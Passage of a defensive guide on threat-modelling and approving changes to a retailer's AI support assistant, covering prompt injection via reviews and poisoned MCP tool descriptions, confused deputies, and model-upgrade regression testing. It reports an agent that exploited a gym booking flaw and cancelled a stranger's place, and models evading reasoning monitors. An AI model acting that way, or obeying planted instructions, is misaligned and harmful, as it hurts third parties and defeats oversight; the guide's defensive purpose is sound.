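| Reviews feed | No, the tickets are already untrusted and staff still send replies | Yes, anyone who can post a review | Yes, no earlier test included a review | One reviewer |

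Only the refund-and-reply tool completes the combination. If reviewers applied only the first test, they would let the other two changes through without asking about the old test results or the thousands of new people whose text could reach the model.

The answers lead to three routes:

- **Pre-approved.** All three answers are no, and the change belongs to a type that the retailer has already cleared within written limits. Lowering a tool's spending limit would qualify. So would replacing an expiring access key with one that has the same permissions.
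- **One reviewer.** The answer to the second or third test is yes, or all three are no but the type isn't on the pre-approved list. Somebody other than the requester reads a change threat model and decides. That person can also pass the request to joint review.
- **Joint review.** The answer to the first test is yes. The assistant's owner, a security specialist and the team that would bear the loss decide together. For refunds, that team is finance.

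Once a system has the full combination, no later change can complete it again, so any change that widens authority, adds writers or replaces the model should also go to joint review. For example, if the retailer approves the refund tool first, the reviews feed would then need joint review as well.

The rule has two drawbacks. Strictly speaking, changing even a comma in the prompt voids the old test results, so spelling corrections will go to a reviewer. A reviewer can spend two minutes on each correction if there are a few a week, but will stop reading them if there are fifty a day. The yes-or-no answers also ignore scale. A feed that three known suppliers can write to gets the same answer as one open to the whole internet, so the reviewer has to judge how much the difference matters.

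A numerical score could reflect scale, but the score Narayanan and Nagaraj use can stay the same when an agent moves to a new model.

### Changes that arrive in pieces

As a single request, the refund-and-reply tool goes to joint review. The refund half could also arrive as a series of smaller requests:

1. The assistant suggests a refund amount in its draft.
2. A button lets an employee pay the suggested amount with one click.
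3. Refunds up to £20 go through without the click, to save time.
4. The limit rises to £30, then £45, then £65.

The third request completes the combination, although the requester might describe it as a small workflow improvement. Each later increase raises the existing limit by at most half, but together they more than triple it. The requester may not be trying to avoid review, since engineers often have good reasons to release work in small steps. The reviewer doesn't need to guess the motive, because the finished system carries the same risk either way.

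For the first test, the reviewer should examine the system as it will be after the change, which will catch the third request however modest it looks. For the second, the reviewer should compare that system with the one the last joint review approved. The baseline threat model should therefore describe the current system, identify the version approved in that review, and list every change since, with dates. A reviewer who compared £65 only with £45 would see a modest increase. For the same reason, the written limits on pre-approved changes should be fixed amounts, not percentages.

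*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) applies the same principle to agent skills, add-ons that give an agent new abilities. It combines the capabilities of several skills into one profile and checks that profile against ten forbidden patterns. A skill that reads private files and another that sends data over the network may each look harmless alone. The paper's version of the trifecta leaves out untrusted content, because that depends on how an attack arrives and not on what a skill can do. The retailer has to include it, because the reviews feed mainly adds new untrusted text.

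Splitting can also happen across systems. One assistant might read the tickets and write summaries, while another reads only the summaries and pays refunds. Neither completes the combination on its own, but the reviewer should treat them as one system because a hostile ticket can influence the summary that the second assistant reads.

Requesters can also describe a change too narrowly. For example, a request may say "Connect to the payment company's server to look up refund status" when the same server also offers a function that pays refunds. OpenAI warns against treating approval of a familiar service as approval of every action it offers. It wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the resource affected and the destination. The reviewer can find these details in the inventory and the server's own list of functions, and should use them to answer the three tests rather than rely on the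 requester's description.

### A one-page change threat model

A request that goes to one reviewer or to joint review needs a change threat model. OpenAI's guide recommends that an agent's threat model connect its authorised task with the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority it can use. The guide also recommends including credible abuse cases, controls with accountable owners, and clear triggers for another review. One page is usually enough for a single change, because the baseline already describes everything that stays the same. The right-hand column below shows the completed form for the reviews feed.

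| Field | What to write | Example: the reviews feed |
|---|---|---|
| What differs | The system before and after, with the answers to the three tests | The assistant will also read up to three public reviews of the product in the ticket. Staff still read and send every reply. No, yes, yes: one reviewer. |
| Trust boundary that moves | Who can now send text or commands across it, and to where | Anyone who buys a product can write text that reaches the model while it handles other customers' tickets. |
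| Worst plausible outcomes | Two or three, each with the steps that lead to it | A planted review makes the model add a link to a fake refund page, and a hurried employee sends it. Or fifty false reviews claim that a kettle melts, and drafts repeat the claim. |
| Controls and owners | What blocks or reveals each outcome, and who maintains it | Reviews from confirmed buyers only (product team). A filter that blocks links to other sites and logs each one (engineering). Review text highlighted in drafts (support). A switch that disconnects the feed (duty engineer). |
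| Evidence | Results for this version, with date and location | Drafts for 200 old tickets run with planted reviews, the filter's log, and a trial of the switch. |
| Conditions that reopen the approval | Events that would make this page wrong | The assistant gains a tool. Staff stop reading every draft. The model changes. Reviews start to come from another site. The filter blocks more than five links in a week. |

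The controls vary in strength. Restricting the feed to confirmed buyers deters casual vandals, but an attacker can get around it by buying one kettle. The link filter is the best protection against the fake refund page because it works even if the model doesn't detect the attack. It doesn't block the false claim that the kettle melts. The retailer depends on an employee to notice that a highlighted sentence is wrong, so the reviewer should ask how many drafts each employee reads in an hour.

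The last row makes approval of the feed conditional on the assistant being able only to write drafts. If the retailer adds the refund tool six months later, the people reviewing that request can see from this page that they must reconsider the feed too.

### Prompts for finding what could go wrong

The outcomes row is the hardest to fill in from scratch. STRIDE's six categories help, as do lists that security organisations have published for AI systems. OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, maintains a Top 10 of risks for applications built on language models. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. OpenAI suggests using STRIDE and ATLAS together when testing how untrusted input could lead to a harmful action.

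MAESTRO is a framework for threat modelling systems built from agents. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has ten phases, which run from the business context to the final documents, and it divides a system into seven layers with a checklist for each. Ten phases are too many for a single change request. The retailer can instead take the checklist for each layer that the change affects:

| Change | MAESTRO layer | Useful prompts from the checklist |
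|---|---|---|
| Refund-and-reply tool | Agent frameworks | Tool misuse, workflow bypass, runaway agents |
| Refund-and-reply tool | Security and compliance | Separation of duties, guardrails while the agent runs |
| Newer model | Foundation model | Prompt injection, output that varies between runs, tool hijacking |
| Reviews feed | Data operations | Poisoned retrieval data, outside data injection, document integrity |

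Each prompt is only a topic, so the requester has to turn it into an event that could happen at the retailer. For example, "runaway agents" might become "the assistant pays the same refund forty times because the payment server is slow to confirm".

MAESTRO also has patterns that cross layers. In one, poisoned data leads to an agent's action, which then affects other systems. This is the danger of combining the reviews feed with the refund tool. Another pattern combines overwhelmed human reviewers with manipulation of their trust. The process also requires at least one preventive and one detective control for every threat rated high or critical, and it flags any threat that has only one control. The link filter in the example is both preventive and detective because it blocks links and keeps a log. The false claims about the kettle have no comparable detective control, so the product team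 might add an alert for a sudden run of similar reviews.

Working from a list tends to produce separate threats, although an attack usually has several steps. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) start with STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP list, then connect individual threats into paths across trust boundaries. Each path has preconditions, an attack that they make possible, and a final impact. For the reviews feed, the precondition is that the software retrieves a planted review. The attack succeeds when the model follows the instructions in that review, and the impact comes when a customer receives the fake link. Writing out the path shows which step each control interrupts. In their threat model of a healthcare assistant, many threats converged on a few main paths and shared weak points, so a control at one of those points could disrupt several attacks. They modelled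 and scored only one design, so the retailer's weak points may be elsewhere.

### How much the methods find

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, compared three threat-modelling methods on one system. They searched the research literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers to eight and chose three methods intended for generative AI:

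- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups a system's assets and gives a list of STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds parts such as prompts to a data-flow diagram and draws threats from ATLAS and another OWASP resource.

The system belonged to a small or medium-sized company and read customers' e-mails and PDF attachments to produce market reports for them. The researchers applied each method to the four processes that involved generative AI and to the data flowing into and out of them. They then checked which entries in the OWASP Top 10 the resulting threats matched.

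| OWASP entry | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption (overload or runaway cost) | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
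| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The tenth entry, which covers weaknesses in how a system stores text for retrieval, did not apply. Of the other nine, the AI-as-a-Service framework found three, and ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each found four.

A team could follow any of these methods carefully and never discuss excessive agency or supply chain weaknesses, which both matter for change control. Excessive agency means giving a system more power or freedom than its job requires, and it is the main concern with the refund tool. Supply chain weaknesses matter whenever a company takes a new model from a supplier. The sorting rule's second test does cover authority directly, and the requester can look for gaps by reading through the OWASP list after using a method.

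Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods after reading a report on the results. They had not used the methods themselves. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven measures, including the effort needed for regular use. The developers asked for templates, brief training and a connection to their ticketing system. A one-page form inside the change record would meet much of that request, although their enthusiasm doesn't show that the form would find more threats.

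One case can't establish which method is best. The researchers did the analysis themselves, so the results partly reflect their skill and their judgement about which threats matched which OWASP entries. Threats outside the OWASP list didn't count. "Found" means that a method produced a threat in the right category, and nobody attacked the system to see whether the threat was real. Another team might easily reverse the one-entry difference between the methods. The supply chain gap seems more likely to recur, because none of the three methods had a way to represent supply chain components or a catalogue of threats to them.

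Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also discuss two earlier studies of STRIDE. In 2015, Scandariato and colleagues concluded that STRIDE takes a relatively long time and that analysts tend to overlook threats. Their study was descriptive, so it can't show whether another method would have done better. In 2025, Mbaka and colleagues studied how people check a STRIDE analysis for completeness and found that written descriptions of the system and its threats sometimes helped more than data-flow diagrams. Neither study was a controlled comparison of how many threats people find with and without STRIDE.

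For the retailer, the 2015 finding is a reason to distrust an empty outcomes row. The reviewer should spend a few minutes looking for threats before reading the requester's list, because reading the list first makes it easier to overlook what the requester missed. Mbaka's result suggests that a requester short of time should write a clear paragraph about what differs before drawing a diagram.

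## Approving a new tool or a wider permission

The refund-and-reply tool goes to joint review because it would let the assistant pay money and send messages that no employee has read. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes tools as the main way an agent causes harm in the real world.

### What to ask, and in what order

Reviewers should first check who controls the tool, because the later checks may not hold if that party is untrustworthy. For example, a spending limit gives little protection if a stranger can rewrite the tool after approval.

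1. **Who runs the tool, and who can alter it after approval?** The tool might be the retailer's own code, a package that somebody else publishes, or a service on another company's server. A sufficient answer names the operator, explains how the retailer confirmed its identity, and lists everyone who can release a new version. A familiar name proves nothing. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes two unofficial packages named after Slack that were available when Slack had no official MCP server.

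2. **Under whose identity does it act?** If the tool borrows a finance manager's login, it can do everything she can, and the logs will show her name. The tool should have its own account with only the permissions it needs. It should also check, on every request, that the customer concerned is entitled to the action.

3. **Which arguments may the model choose?** Arguments are the values that go into a tool call, such as an order number, an amount and a card. A planted instruction can influence any value the model chooses. A sufficient answer lists which values the model chooses and which ones ordinary software sets, with limits that the software enforces. A line in the system prompt about staying under £20 is only a request.

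4. **Who can write what the tool returns?** The result goes back into the model's input. A parcel-tracking tool, for example, might return a delivery note that a stranger typed. The requester should name the writers of each returned field and remove any field the assistant doesn't need.

5. **What becomes possible in combination with the tools already present?** *Trivial Trojans* (2025) describes a weather server that cannot query a banking server itself but can instruct the assistant to do it. The reviewer should go through the inventory and ask what each existing tool could pass to the new one, and the reverse.

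6. **Can someone cap, confirm or undo an action?** The answer should give a limit per action and per day, say which actions wait for a person, and describe a successful trial of the undo step. If nobody can undo an action, as with a sent message, the limits have to be tighter.

7. **Who can switch the tool off, and how?** Deleting the tool from the model's list may leave a working credential behind, so the retailer also has to revoke the credential. It needs a fallback too, because tools can stop working without warning. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote MCP servers that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent in twelve weeks.

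The reviewer asks the same questions about a wider permission for an existing tool, but can reuse any answer that is still true. Raising a refund limit from £20 to £30 doesn't change who runs the tool, but it makes a successful attack worth more.

### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The model reads the descriptions of all connected tools, including tools it never calls.

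*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models obey such instructions. It used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and added a poisoned tool for each test. In one example, the description of a fake security tool included an instruction to read the user's private login key before any file operation. The user then asked the model to create a file. An attack counted as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to do the harmful thing, so the poisoned tool itself never ran.

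Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average. The highest rate was 72.8 per cent, against OpenAI's o1-mini. The model that refused most often did so in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The paper also gives a total of 1,348 test cases, but its figures for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.

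Researchers have found few poisoned tool descriptions in public registries. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and found no overt tool poisoning, although the scanner could miss disguised instructions. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found six suspicious descriptions on another registry, four of which were demonstrations.

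The check is still worth making because it takes only a few minutes. Wang and colleagues found that an effective poisoned description contains a trigger, a harmful action and a plausible excuse. The attack text they reused from older tests had no trigger and almost never worked. A reviewer should therefore question any instruction in a description about what the model should do before, after or instead of using another tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, warns that attackers can hide text with invisible characters, so the reviewer should read the raw text that reaches the model.

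### A tool that changes after approval

*ETDI* (2025) explains how an approved tool can change without anyone noticing. The program that connects a model to its tools typically asks for approval once and does not recheck the tool's full definition before later calls. If the tool's name stays the same, the user may never see another approval request.

This happened with postmark-mcp, a package that let assistants send e-mail. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every e-mail to the developer's server. The e-mail company Postmark said in its *Security Alert* that the package impersonated the company and had no connection with it. The developer deleted the package from npm, the public site that distributed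 it, but copies already installed kept working.

The number of stolen e-mails is unknown. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, assumed that about 300 organisations were using this one and guessed that it stole 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails a day. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads.

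Koi reports that nothing else changed in the malicious version, so comparing the tool's description with an approved copy would have shown no difference. Version pinning would have kept users on a clean version until somebody decided to upgrade.

Kraishan's census measured how often servers change for any reason, covering all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertised, and 40.6 per cent had made at least one change while keeping the same identifiers. Most of that second group had only rewritten a description. The servers that changed what they advertised make up only about a fifth of the registry.

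More worryingly, 370 servers had kept their names but moved their remote addresses to different hosts. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so Kraishan could not measure changes to the tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* did compare tools, and found that the latest versions of its servers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 per cent.

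### A trusted tool that acts for the wrong person

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that reads a bug report in which an attacker asks for a secret access token "for debugging". The assistant fetches the token with a legitimate tool, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or alter the tool.

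A thief could send the retailer a ticket that quotes another customer's order number and asks for the refund on a new card. The payment company would see a valid request from the retailer's account and pay the refund.

In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured whether MCP servers check who is calling them. Their software traced the code that runs between a tool call and a sensitive operation, and made test calls to some servers. Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4 per cent) had authorisation that was missing, stored from an earlier call or shared between callers. For example, a server might require a login once and then accept calls from any program that can reach it.

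The figure of nearly half doesn't measure how many servers attackers could exploit, since a stored login may do little harm on a laptop where only one program can reach the server. Results also depend heavily on what researchers count. Kraishan looked for servers that pass a caller's credential on to another service and found the pattern in only 98 of 14,353. A more common fault was accepting network connections too freely, for instance because somebody had switched off the server's login. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that this affected 6.8 per cent of the scanned servers.

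The requester should therefore show the reviewer that the server refuses a call from a second account that has no right to the action, not only that the server requires a login.

### What six national cyber agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one scenario, which resembles the retailer's plan, an organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts, then adds another supplier's scheduling component without properly reviewing its access. An attacker takes over the component, exploits permissions that the agent checked only at start-up, and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

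The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs. They also recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed and having the system check authorisation on every request. An agent should never be able to change its own privileges.

For third-party components, the agencies recommend verifying the source, keeping a registry of trusted components, and limiting agents to approved tools and versions that are regularly rechecked. They also ask for plain tool descriptions, because agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive ones.

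Progressive deployment means giving an agent little access and independence at first, then adding more as the organisation learns how it behaves. The agencies want continuous evaluation to guide both increases and reductions, so a bad result should lead the organisation to take access away.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but organisations already use them for more than that. The agencies report that agents support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, and according to Koi, the e-mails exposed by postmark-mcp included invoices and password resets. The guidance also contains controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring several agents and a person to agree, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept to low-risk tasks.

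Caution is well justified, since the agencies warn that methods for testing agents are still immature. But a task's risk depends partly on its limits. Refunding £20 to the card that paid is much safer than refunding any amount to any card. Limits do less to reduce the task's sensitivity, because the assistant still reads customers' names and addresses. On a strict reading, the guidance rules out the retailer's plan. The reviewers can still approve it, but they should record that they are departing from the advice, explain why, and name the person who accepts the risk.

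### The gym booking of August 2026

An agent can misuse a tool without any attacker. On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked an agent to book a popular gym class. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with a model that Willison (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot And Removes User*, the agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

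Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list. In a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, it described this as a test and reported that he had moved from fourth to third. Andrew asked it to restore the other person's place, but it could not.

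IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the website displayed booking limits that its underlying system didn't enforce, and that nothing checked whether a reservation belonged to the user cancelling it. The public account of the flaw comes mainly from Andrew and the agent's messages, because the software company would not discuss security matters with ABC.

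Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the next day by recommending that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly when those actions could affect other users. The case also suggests three checks for the refund tool:

- The agent treated a question as permission to act. A customer who asks "Could I get a refund for this?" may only want to know the policy, so the retailer should require an explicit request before it pays.
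- The agent tested an action by carrying it out on a real person. The refund tool needs a test mode that moves no money.
- The gym's limits existed only on the screen. The retailer has to enforce its spending cap in the software that makes the payment.

### Comparing the main controls

An allow list names the tools and versions that an assistant may use and blocks everything else. A private registry is the organisation's own store of reviewed tools that its teams install from. A narrow wrapper is a small program that sits between the model and a tool and passes on only permitted requests. Human confirmation means the agent waits for a person to approve an action.

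| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow list | Tools and versions that nobody has reviewed | Misuse of an approved tool; changes on a remote server that keeps its version number | Reviewing updates, with a delay for security fixes |
| Private registry | Look-alike packages and unexpected replacements | Flaws that reviewers overlook; changes to remote services | Storing, checking and updating copies |
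| Narrow wrapper | Forbidden recipients, amounts and actions, even if the model follows a planted instruction | Bad decisions within the limits; malicious code in the tool behind it | Engineering time to build and maintain it |
| Human confirmation | Errors that a person can see before the action | Hidden effects; requests that people approve without reading | Staff time and delay on every action |

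The postmark-mcp case shows how differently these controls work. An allow list fixed to version 1.0.15 would have blocked the malicious update until somebody reviewed it. A private registry could have prevented the installation altogether if the reviewer had asked Postmark whether the package was genuine. A wrapper that checked the recipient would have missed the hidden copy, as would an employee confirming each e-mail, because the package added the copy after receiving the request.

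A listing in a public registry is no substitute for this review. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* notes that the public registry requires only proof that the publisher owns a code repository or web domain. Popularity is also a weak guide. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars (users' marks of approval on GitHub) and the number of problems the scanner detected, though popular servers did somewhat better after accounting for size and age.

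Keeping a private registry current takes regular work. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers in the official registry for 89 days. On a typical day, 1.47 per cent of the entries changed in some way. At that rate, a private registry of 50 servers would have about 22 changes a month, although a few busy servers might account for most of them. Bharti recommends rechecking a server's description as soon as its text changes, with periodic checks of the whole registry. Concentrating on servers that changed often in the past works poorly, because rechecking the top 5 per cent caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. The study covers short registry descriptions and doesn't measure changes to the tools themselves.

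Human confirmation is easy to add, but every action it covers takes staff time. If the assistant proposes 200 refunds a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, confirmation takes 100 minutes. An employee who spends five seconds on each can finish in 17 minutes, but probably won't open the order record. The confirmation screen should show the order, amount and recipient that the software will actually use, since the model's own summary could be wrong. Confirmation also has to be compulsory. *Trivial Trojans* points out that MCP's documentation recommends it but the protocol doesn't enforce it. The six agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

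The wrapper should be the main control on the refund tool. Refunds are frequent and follow simple rules, which software can apply consistently however many requests arrive. The wrapper can also give the model a tool description written by the retailer, so text from the payment company's server never reaches the model. Human confirmation is better reserved for large or unusual refunds, which an employee has time to investigate. An allow list is worth having in either case because it takes little effort to maintain when the assistant has only a few tools. A private registry makes more sense for a company where many teams install packages.

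### A conditional approval for the refund-and-reply tool

The original request would let the assistant refund orders and send any reply it wrote. The reviewers approve something narrower, on these conditions:

| Question | Condition |
|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The payment company runs the refund service. The retailer runs the wrapper, and two engineers must approve any change to it. |
| Whose identity? | The wrapper has its own payment account, which can only issue refunds. It accepts only tickets from signed-in customers who have selected "request a refund". |
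| Which arguments? | The model chooses an amount and one of five reasons. Software takes the order from the customer's account and sets the recipient. |
| What comes back? | The model receives only "paid", "refused" or "error". |
| Which combinations? | No other agent may use the wrapper. The reviews feed stays disconnected until a joint review considers the two together. |
| What limits? | The assistant may refund up to £20 per order and £500 per day in total. An employee decides anything above either limit. |
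| How does it stop? | The duty engineer revokes the payment account's credential, and staff handle refunds as they do today. The engineer tests this every month. |
| Who owns it? | The approval names the head of customer support as owner, with a deputy. Finance accepts the possible loss in writing. |

The assistant can refund only the card that paid for the order and can send messages only to the e-mail address recorded at purchase. A thief who wrote a convincing ticket could still trigger an undeserved refund, but the real customer would receive it. The assistant may send only a standard confirmation with the amount filled in, so a planted instruction can't add an address or a false promise. Staff continue to read and send every other reply.

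The £20 limit applies to the order, not to each payment. Otherwise, a slow connection could lead the assistant to pay the same £20 refund repeatedly.

Before release, an engineer tests the wrapper without the model by requesting a £21 refund, a second refund on an order that has reached its limit, a refund to a different card and a refund on another customer's order. The wrapper must refuse all four. These tests are stronger evidence than a similar trial of the model, because the wrapper applies fixed rules and should give the same answer every time. The retailer also runs old tickets through the complete system in test mode to see whether the assistant proposes sensible amounts.

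The approval covers two stages. For the first 500 refunds, an employee must confirm each payment. If employees correct five or fewer, the owner may allow automatic payments within the limits. If they correct more, employees keep confirming payments and the tool returns to joint review. Both stages are agreed now so that no one later mistakes the removal of human confirmation for a minor improvement.

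Some losses remain possible. A customer can lie about a late parcel and receive £20, and the assistant can make a poor decision within its limits. If a serious problem goes unnoticed over a weekend, the retailer could lose £500 a day, or £1,000 in total. If finance won't accept that, the reviewers can lower the daily cap or switch off automatic refunds when nobody is on duty.

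## Approving a model upgrade

The supplier of the retailer's model says it will retire the current version in six months and recommends a newer one. When the assistant could only write drafts, the sorting rule sent this change to a single reviewer. Suppose the refund tool has since completed its 500 supervised payments with few corrections, so the assistant now pays small refunds without an employee's confirmation. An attacker who misleads the new model could now make it pay out money, so the upgrade goes to joint review.

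The retailer's approvals depend on how the old model behaved in this particular assistant. The newer model scores higher on the published tests, but a model can improve on all of them and still behave differently in ways that matter here.

### How a better model can void an approval

A newer model may refuse every planted instruction in the retailer's collection and still follow one that its predecessor ignored. For example, the old model might have ignored a planted instruction in Welsh because it handled Welsh poorly. If the new model handles Welsh well, that attack may start to work.

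A new model may also use tools more readily than the old one. Suppose the old model paid 20 of every 100 refund requests and passed the rest to staff, while the new one pays 45. Each payment stays within the £20 limit, but the total now reaches the £500 daily cap by lunchtime, and finance accepted the possible loss when payments were rarer. The new model may also do more than a customer asks, for example by refunding £20 when the customer wanted only £5 for a dented lid.

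Filters can fail without any attack. The retailer's rule against card numbers in drafts looks for sixteen digits in a row, so it will miss them if the new model puts a space after every fourth digit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem with its own software. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this OpenAI model's written reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models that AISI's tools sometimes missed statements they were meant to detect.

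A model may also evade monitors that read its written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could do this, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. Yet Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. A reviewer who asked only whether Astra was safer than Sol would miss that one protection had improved while another had weakened.

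A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI asked three OpenAI models to take over a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and it was much simpler than most real ones, so the result is a poor guide to what would happen at a real company. It is still a good reason to check what an upgraded agent can reach. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

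### Questions for the gate

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which approvals relied on the old model's behaviour? | A list of change records that cite tests or live results from the old model, with a decision to keep, repeat or withdraw each approval |
| Which supplier defaults changed? | The supplier's notes, and the complete settings for the same request to each version |
| How do old and new compare on the organisation's own attacks and tasks? | Results for both versions, with the number of attempts and the age of the attacks |
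| Does the new model act outside its instructions? | Trials in which the permitted route fails and a forbidden one looks open |
| Can the old model be restored, and until when? | A timed trial of switching back, and the supplier's retirement date |

The retailer answers the first question by searching its change records. The four tests of the refund wrapper are still valid because no model took part in them. The 500 supervised refunds show only that the old model chose sensible amounts. The permission to pay without confirmation therefore lapses, and employees must confirm the new model's refunds until it has completed 500.

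Defaults are easy to overlook because nobody at the retailer chose them. A supplier might change the default for how long the model reasons before answering, how long its replies can be, or whether it may call several tools at once. Any option the retailer left blank takes the new value. A reviewer should first read a page like OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Setting every available option explicitly is safer still, because the next upgrade then can't change it unnoticed.

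The comparison on the retailer's own attacks and tasks takes the most work. It also helps meet ETSI's requirement to re-run evaluations on released models.

### Whether capability predicts security

The retailer could test less if more capable models were reliably more secure. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) examined this by attacking 34 models under the same conditions.

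An agent may call its model many times during one task, and its path can vary from run to run. Two models in the same agent can therefore soon face different situations, which makes them hard to compare. The researchers avoid this by freezing an agent at one moment, in what they call a threat snapshot. It contains everything the model receives in a single call, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and the tool descriptions. They insert an attack and score the model's output from 0 to 1 by how fully it achieves the attacker's aim. They can then swap the model and keep everything else the same.

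The 30 snapshots cover ten applications, including a travel planner that reads hostile web pages and a shopping agent that can arrange refunds. Each application has three levels of defence: a basic system prompt, a stronger prompt, and the basic prompt with the same model also acting as a judge.

To collect realistic attacks, the researchers ran an online game in which 947 people tried to break the applications. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers tried the successful ones on seven models and kept 210 of the strongest. In the final test, each model faced 21 attacks in every snapshot, each repeated five times because output varies. A model's vulnerability score is the average of those 3,150 results.

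More capable models were generally more secure, but the two most capable ranked 8th and 14th for security. Claude Haiku 4.5, from one of Anthropic's smaller model lines, ranked first. Model size had no meaningful effect, and newer models were only slightly more secure on average. Reasoning before answering usually helped, except in the smallest models, so changing the default amount of reasoning could affect security even if the model stayed the same.

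Security also varied with the type of task. A model that resists instructions typed by a user might still obey those in a document or tool description. The study tested single calls to models from 2025 and did not measure how well they did their intended jobs. Its overall correlation could help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but the exceptions are too large for the retailer to assume that a particular upgrade will be more secure.

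### How many attempts a comparison needs

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests on a new version to see whether anything has got worse. If the retailer tests the new model on 300 tickets with planted instructions and the model resists all of them, its true attack success rate could still be above zero.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound:

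*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With no successes in 300 attempts, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate for attacks like these is below 0.99 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. With no successes in only 50 attempts, the bound would be about 6 per cent.

An attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time can still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and a fraudster with a simple program could send 100 tickets in an afternoon.

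Comparing two versions takes many more attempts than putting a bound on one. The number needed for each version is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, which is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. For rates of 3 and 5 per cent, the formula gives about 1,500 attempts per version, or 3,000 in total.

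With 200 attempts per version, the retailer would detect that difference only about 17 per cent of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" from such a small test offers little reassurance. Larger differences take far fewer attempts to detect, and about 40 per version would usually distinguish 6 per cent from 29 per cent.

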